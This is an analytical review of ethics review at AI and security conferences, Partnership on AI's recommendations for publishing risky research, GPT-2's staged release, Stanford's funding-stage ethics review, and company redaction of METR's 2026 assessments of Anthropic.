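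The 2023 chairs published no figures on decisions. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) covers a main track of 21,575 submissions but includes no figures on ethics reviews. At the 2023 rate, reviewers would have flagged about 690 of those submissions. Two ethics reviews for each would take at least 276 people, at five papers per person.

### The Code of Ethics as a ground for rejection

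NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023, after several years of work on its norms for submissions (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*). Technical reviewers now flag papers for possible violations of the code, and the conference can reject a paper that breaks it or withdraw one it has already published.

The code contains a few firm rules. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Researchers must pay crowd workers at least the local minimum wage, and should not use withdrawn datasets except to audit or criticise them. The code is much less strict about the downstream consequences that most concerned Srikumar and colleagues. NeurIPS mostly asks researchers to "consider" whether others could use their work to discriminate, deceive or cause accidents, and to communicate the risks they know about. An author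 can do this in a paragraph, so these parts of the code are a weak basis for rejecting a paper.

NeurIPS says in its 2026 call for ethics reviewers that it rejects papers on ethical grounds only for gross violations of the code. When it did so in the past, the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. The policy protects authors from public attacks over a mistaken flag. It also keeps outsiders from doing much of the research on ethics review that the Comment called for, unless the organisers share their data.

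### NAACL 2021 and its two verdicts

The ethics committee at NAACL 2021 had the same educational aims as NeurIPS 2021 but filtered the flags before reviewing papers. According to the ethics chairs' report, technical reviewers flagged 156 submissions across three tracks, including 143 of 1,797 in the main track. The chairs asked reviewers who had given no reason to supply one or withdraw the flag. After this step and a quick check, 113 papers remained, and two committee members read each one. No member reviewed a paper from their own country, to reduce the risk of reprisals.

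The ethics reviewers looked at how the authors had done the research, how they described it and what the technology might do. Of the 30 papers that still had a chance of acceptance, the ethics chairs then recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting four on ethical grounds. Others made the final decisions, and the chairs did not know which of the 30 might have been rejected for unrelated reasons.

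NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports that seven papers received conditional acceptances and six of them were ultimately accepted. For most of the seven, the authors had to explain how they had treated human participants, what their IRB had approved, or whether they had followed the terms of service of the websites they took data from.

The programme chairs called ethics review highly valuable but very difficult to do well. They felt they lacked the time and expertise to judge questions about data and copyright, and that a conference committee was the wrong body for this work. They wanted IRBs and university legal departments to do it, and proposed that the conference accept approval from an author's institution as sufficient. They suggested that the ACL might set up its own standing board for authors without an IRB.

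Bender and Fort, the ethics chairs, drew nearly the opposite conclusion and hoped that ethics would become a routine part of peer review. But they agreed with the programme chairs about timing, and wrote that nothing in an ethics section can remedy data collection that violated people's privacy.

The programme chairs have a good case on the treatment of participants, but not on downstream consequences, which IRBs do not normally consider. They acknowledged that IRBs would need to learn about AI's effects on society. Until that happens, no one would review those effects under their proposal.

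### Flags in ACL Rolling Review

ARR has since become stricter about flags. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, its ethics chairs, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), complain that a "huge majority" of flagged papers arrive without a usable reason, although ARR requires one. They tell reviewers not to flag a paper merely because it lacks an ethics section, uses human annotators or deals with medicine or law. A reviewer who has identified a copyright or consent problem should usually raise it with the authors instead of flagging the paper. ARR reserves full ethics review for research that poses "an increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of the field.

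That threshold saves effort, but it makes the field's existing habits the standard. If most researchers scrape personal data without asking, another paper that does so falls within the norms, so ethics review would catch unusual papers but miss harmful practices that are common.

About 4 per cent of ARR submissions have received a full ethics review, according to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*. An ethics chair decides whether a flagged paper needs one and, if so, a single ethics reviewer reads it. At NeurIPS 2021, pairs of ethics reviewers disagreed on about a quarter of papers. If ARR's reviewers disagree as often, the advice on many papers depends on which reviewer is assigned, and nobody will notice because there is no second review to compare with the first.

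ACL tries to limit one source of disagreement by asking ethics reviewers to base each objection on its code of ethics rather than the law of their own country. In ACL's example, a reviewer who objects that annotators earned less than the British minimum wage should instead ask whether the annotators earned a living wage where they live.

### Whether the practice spread

ICLR had ethics reviewers by the time the Comment appeared. ICLR (2023) describes conditional acceptance as a new experiment at that year's conference and reports five cases. The other papers in ethics review were either accepted after their authors clarified something or rejected on technical merit, so ICLR seems to have rejected none on ethical grounds alone. It gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, which saved effort but meant that fewer of the weaker papers received advice.

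There is little evidence of ethics review at computer vision conferences. Bengio and colleagues included CVPR in a 2021 list of conferences that had taken steps on ethics, "including introducing ethics review processes", but the list covers several kinds of measures. A year later, Srikumar et al. found nothing comparable to NeurIPS's ethics review at the leading vision conferences. CVPR's later guidelines show that it expects authors to think about ethics, but not that people with relevant expertise read flagged papers.

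Computer security conferences have gone further. Hantke and colleagues found that two of the four leading conferences, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security, set up research ethics committees in 2022. NDSS now has one too, while CCS leaves ethical questions to its track chairs. One or two committee members read a flagged paper and ask the authors questions through the submission system. As at NeurIPS, they can only make recommendations, and the programme chairs decide.

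The Comment probably did not cause this. It appeared in December of the year the first committees were set up, and the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed gave other reasons. They most often mentioned a paper accepted by IEEE S&P in 2021, whose authors had sent deliberately flawed code to Linux developers without their consent. Some also mentioned the growing number of submissions, which made it impossible for a whole programme committee to discuss each paper in one room.

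The interviewees generally considered the power to reject papers essential, because researchers who don't care about ethics would otherwise have no reason to change. But one interviewee recalled a paper that was rejected on ethical grounds by one of the four conferences and accepted by another. Others worried, as the NeurIPS chairs had, that technical reviewers overlook ethical problems, and one suggested that the committees also read a random sample of unflagged papers. This would let a conference estimate how many problems its reviewers miss, which it can't do by searching for known keywords.

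Security researchers also have some experience with the experiments that Srikumar and colleagues wanted. A senior interviewee complained that every programme chair wants to try something new and that the conferences run "a little too many experiments without evaluating them".

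## The dispute over how risky AI research should be published

Most of the problems that ethics reviewers found could be fixed, for example with a fuller discussion or a different dataset. But some research is risky because its methods work well enough to be misused. Film studios can use a better method for swapping faces in video, but so can people who make fake pornography, and discussing this risk in the paper doesn't prevent it. A conference that receives such a paper has to decide whether to publish it, how much of it to publish, and when.

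Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper about these decisions, followed two years of meetings with people across the field. Rosie Campbell led the writing, with help from several people who later co-wrote the Comment, including Srikumar and Abuhamad.

### The six recommendations

Two of the recommendations are for individual researchers, who should report more in their papers and discuss the consequences of their work with colleagues. A paper should state how large an advance it makes, what the work is for, what its effects might be and how much computing it took. The computing figure helps others estimate what a malicious group would need to build something similar. Two more are for heads of laboratories and research teams, who should review possible consequences while a project is still taking shape and commend researchers who point out harmful ones.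 The last two are for conferences and journals.

Under the fifth recommendation, ordinary peer reviewers judge how well authors have thought about the effects of their research after publication. Partnership on AI compares this to judging whether authors have dealt properly with earlier literature. Reviewers can count a shallow discussion against a paper, but they do not decide whether the research is too dangerous to publish.

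Under the sixth, a separate group of experts from several disciplines makes that decision for papers that pose a significant risk but are otherwise good enough to accept. The group looks for a way to publish the work in some form. They might redact the details a malicious reader would need, release the work in stages, or give the code only to vetted people.

The two tasks are kept apart because, if reviewers could reject a paper for the dangers its authors describe, authors would have an incentive to describe few of them. Partnership on AI therefore warns the experts against relying only on the authors' own list of risks. Stanford University saw a version of this problem when it began asking applicants for some research grants to describe the social risks of their projects. According to Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*,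 early applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely. The organisers then also required applicants to explain what they would do about each risk.

Separating the tasks only partly solves the problem, because the experts see a paper only if someone flags it, and a frank account of its dangers makes it easy to flag. Authors who leave out the dangers may avoid expert review if the reviewers don't notice them, and at NeurIPS 2021 two committees reading the same papers mostly flagged different ones. A conference could avoid this by choosing papers for expert review by subject. Partnership on AI suggests sorting AI research into risk levels, as biologists do with laboratory work, and lists features that might put research in a higher level, such as the ability to impersonate people. It admits that the field has not agreed on what counts as risky.

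The white paper also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that larger contributions need more original reflection. Researchers who slightly improve the accuracy of face recognition can cite existing work on surveillance and add a sentence or two, while those who introduce an entirely new technique should write much more. This saves time and should lead to fewer statements that repeat the same general warnings.

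Partnership on AI worries that authors might understate their contribution to avoid the work. That seems likely to be rare, because reviewers also judge papers on novelty and few authors would risk rejection to avoid writing an extra page. A better objection is that a small advance can be dangerous. Partnership on AI accepts in a footnote that an incremental improvement could push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and leaves such cases to the expert group.

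### Staged release and GPT-2

OpenAI had tried staged release two years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions. It feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released larger versions of the model over the next nine months. The first version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and finally the full model with about 1.5 billion. Meanwhile, it monitored online forums and gave four research institutions access to the larger models to study misuse, bias and ways of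 detecting machine-written text.

Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse but no sign of anyone attempting it on a large scale, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to have little technical skill. The researchers warn that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

This does not show that the delay prevented any harm, because OpenAI would have found the same thing if GPT-2 had never been dangerous. Most of the authors also worked at OpenAI. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) write in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that many prominent researchers were very critical. One of them, Zachary Lipton, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype.

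Some evidence supports the charge of futility. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich had planned to do the same, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concede that secrecy could no longer work once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, because a motivated group could reproduce the larger ones. Staged release can therefore delay access to a model only until another group releases its own version.

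A leak can further shorten the delay before a model's weights (its trained parameters) become public. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), they leaked after 12 days.

Staged release also gives a company control over who studies its model first. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose these researchers, so that they don't have to fear losing access if they publish unflattering findings.

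### Caution against openness

Supporters of review argue that researchers know best what their methods can do and where they fail, often before anyone else has heard of the work, and can still change the project. Partnership on AI adds that governments and companies pay for AI research because they expect it to affect the world, so researchers cannot disclaim responsibility for those effects. Biosecurity researchers already accept some responsibility for how others might use their findings, and have built rules and institutions to manage it. On this view, even a review that misses many risks is worth having, because most papers currently get no such review.

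Defenders of openness can point out that publication lets other researchers find errors, reproduce results and build on them, and lets people study a danger and develop defences. Much valuable technology came from research with no obvious use, which a committee looking for social benefit might have discouraged. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that secrecy could concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy laboratories and countries.

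The white paper's own list of risks supports several of these objections. Reviewers are already overworked, and writing statements takes authors' time away from research. Judgements about risk depend on values and culture, and authors may find it hard to express a fine moral distinction in a second language. Like Prunkl and colleagues, Partnership on AI also warns of resentment and false comfort. A published list of possible misuses might even guide criminals. Partnership on AI responds by treating the recommendations as a first step and adjusting them with experience, which is reasonable but means that the first authors and reviewers bear the consequences of the mistakes.

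Some researchers also say that they cannot predict the consequences of their work. This is a fair objection for basic methods, since a new way of training models could be used in almost any application. The white paper acknowledges that the possible consequences of such a method are too many to list. It says that nobody expects a complete forecast and that the ability to anticipate harm will improve with practice, but it cites no evidence of this.

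The Stanford scheme provides some evidence that outsiders can see ethical issues that applicants miss. Its reviewers, some from the applicants' own broad field, raised new issues in 26 of 35 proposals, though nobody has checked how many of those concerns were justified.

Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that most people in this dispute value both openness and caution, but disagree on three factual questions: how harmful misuse and secrecy would each be, whether holding research back works when someone else may publish it anyway, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. GPT-2 provides some evidence on whether holding research back works. The question of timing has changed most since 2019, when the argument started over a model that could write a coherent page.

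### Scoring risk

In May 2020 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) held two public consultations for the Partnership on AI's project. Its report proposes a scoring system to make judgements of risk less arbitrary. Each type of risk would have a weight for its severity. Reviewers would score the likelihood of each type from 0 to 5, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. A paper whose average total across reviewers was above a fixed threshold might face rejection, an expert panel or stricter conditions.

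A single total score can hide the most important risk. Suppose one paper has three minor risks, each with a weight of 2 and a likelihood of 4, and another has one catastrophic risk with a weight of 10 and a likelihood of 1. The first paper scores 24 and the second scores 10. Whoever sets the weights can correct this, but then most of the judgement lies in choosing the weights.

The institute also discusses the risk that stricter norms might hurt newcomers from countries with little AI research, who are less likely to know the rules, and might drive risky work into a "black market" beyond the reach of critics. It considers the black market unlikely because researchers need prestigious publications to advance their careers. To prevent discrimination, it suggests that publishers keep a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection. Such a list would also help malicious readers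 identify papers rejected as dangerous.

### What a biosecurity board can do

The United States set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax attacks that followed. It advises on biological research that has a legitimate purpose but could be misused. In its best-known case, the board recommended redacting parts of research on how H5N1 avian influenza might spread between mammals, and in 2012 the journal *Nature* considered doing so. The board reversed its recommendation after the researchers submitted a revised manuscript.

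The case shows that a board can give editors expertise they lack and can reconsider its advice when authors revise a paper. Partnership on AI points out that, because the board reversed its advice, nobody knows whether the original advice would have been followed, so the case does not show that a board can stop publication. The board is also American, while journals and laboratories are all over the world. Partnership on AI still encourages AI researchers to consider a similar body, preferably before a disaster forces them to.

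Biologists have not settled how to publish risky research either. In 2018 a journal published a description of how to synthesise horsepox, although microbiologists feared that it could help someone bring back smallpox.

Computer security has a more routine procedure, in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker before publishing, which leaves time for a repair. Partnership on AI explains on its project page why this is hard for AI researchers to copy. Microsoft can repair a fault in Windows, but no company can repair the weaknesses in human eyesight that realistic fake video exploits. Researchers could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but they would have to check who these people are, and their inquiries might reveal the danger.

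### Reviewing the plan before the research

Researchers submit a paper to a conference only after they have chosen their data and built their system. Bernstein and colleagues argue that ethics review at that stage comes too late, and their alternative is Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. A university institute that funds AI research releases a grant only after the applicants complete this review, so even researchers who would never volunteer for one must go through it.

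Applicants submit a statement, usually a page or more, with their proposal. They describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then explain the principles they will follow to reduce those risks and how the project applies those principles. The institute first chooses, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of an interdisciplinary panel then read each one, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases and asks some applicants to respond. It can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

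In one case, a team proposed to measure stress at work with sensors, which an employer could use to spy on staff. The panel asked for specific safeguards. The team promised to explain the system's privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project, and the panel supported the grant.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six of the large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41. That fits the panel's aim of helping researchers improve their plans, but it also means the threat of losing a grant was never tested.

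Researchers from 23 of the small projects, apparently 26 people, answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, although about eight would do so only if required. Fifty-eight per cent said the review had influenced the design of their project. Most of these people had not been asked to respond to the review comments, so writing the statement and reading the comments may account for much of that influence.

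The interviews, which covered 15 projects, suggest a smaller effect. Four interviewees could name a specific change, and one of them said the team might reorganise its research around privacy. Six others expected the review to influence their projects later. One said the panel's concerns about data collection came too late because the team had already collected the data. Several wanted more guidance, including help in deciding whether benefits outweighed risks. Some researchers had applied partly because of the review, and nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand, so the results probably overstate the scheme's effect.

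A review at the funding stage can change a project in ways that a conference review cannot. But a funding review cannot address unexpected dangerous results, and it does not cover companies that fund their own research.

### Preprints and company secrets

Conferences have lost much of their power to hold research back because authors can publish without them. The 2026 NeurIPS rules allow authors to post a paper online before or during review without being rejected for doing so. If ethics reviewers then recommend redacting a section, anyone can still read it in the preprint. If NeurIPS later withdrew the paper, the paper would lose its prestige, but the information would remain in circulation. A company can also release a model without a conference's approval.

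Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as making users agree to a code of conduct. Such an agreement offers little protection against a determined criminal, who can sign it and then break it. Authors should also make code, weights and settings accessible for outside scrutiny, and provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. For a dangerous model, this openness conflicts with the need for safeguards, and NeurIPS does not specify which takes priority. Authors can partly ease this conflict because a description of the code can count towards reproducibility.

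The wider disagreement continues. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports discussions in which some participants wanted openness to be mandatory, while others thought responsible openness required selective limits.

Companies make such decisions themselves. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reporting that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

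Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

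The white paper includes redaction as an option for independent experts to consider, but here the company decided what to remove. Redacting for its stated reason could serve safety, since a faster race might be more dangerous, but it also protects a commercial lead. Partnership on AI had warned that a company might protect its intellectual property in the name of responsible publication, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered here. Readers lose a considerable amount because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

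Redactions had mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Giving a trusted outsider the full evidence is still better than publishing only the company's account. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish that criticism, but it saw the private evidence only because Anthropic chose to share it. The neutral board proposed in 2021 would have taken that choice away from the company.
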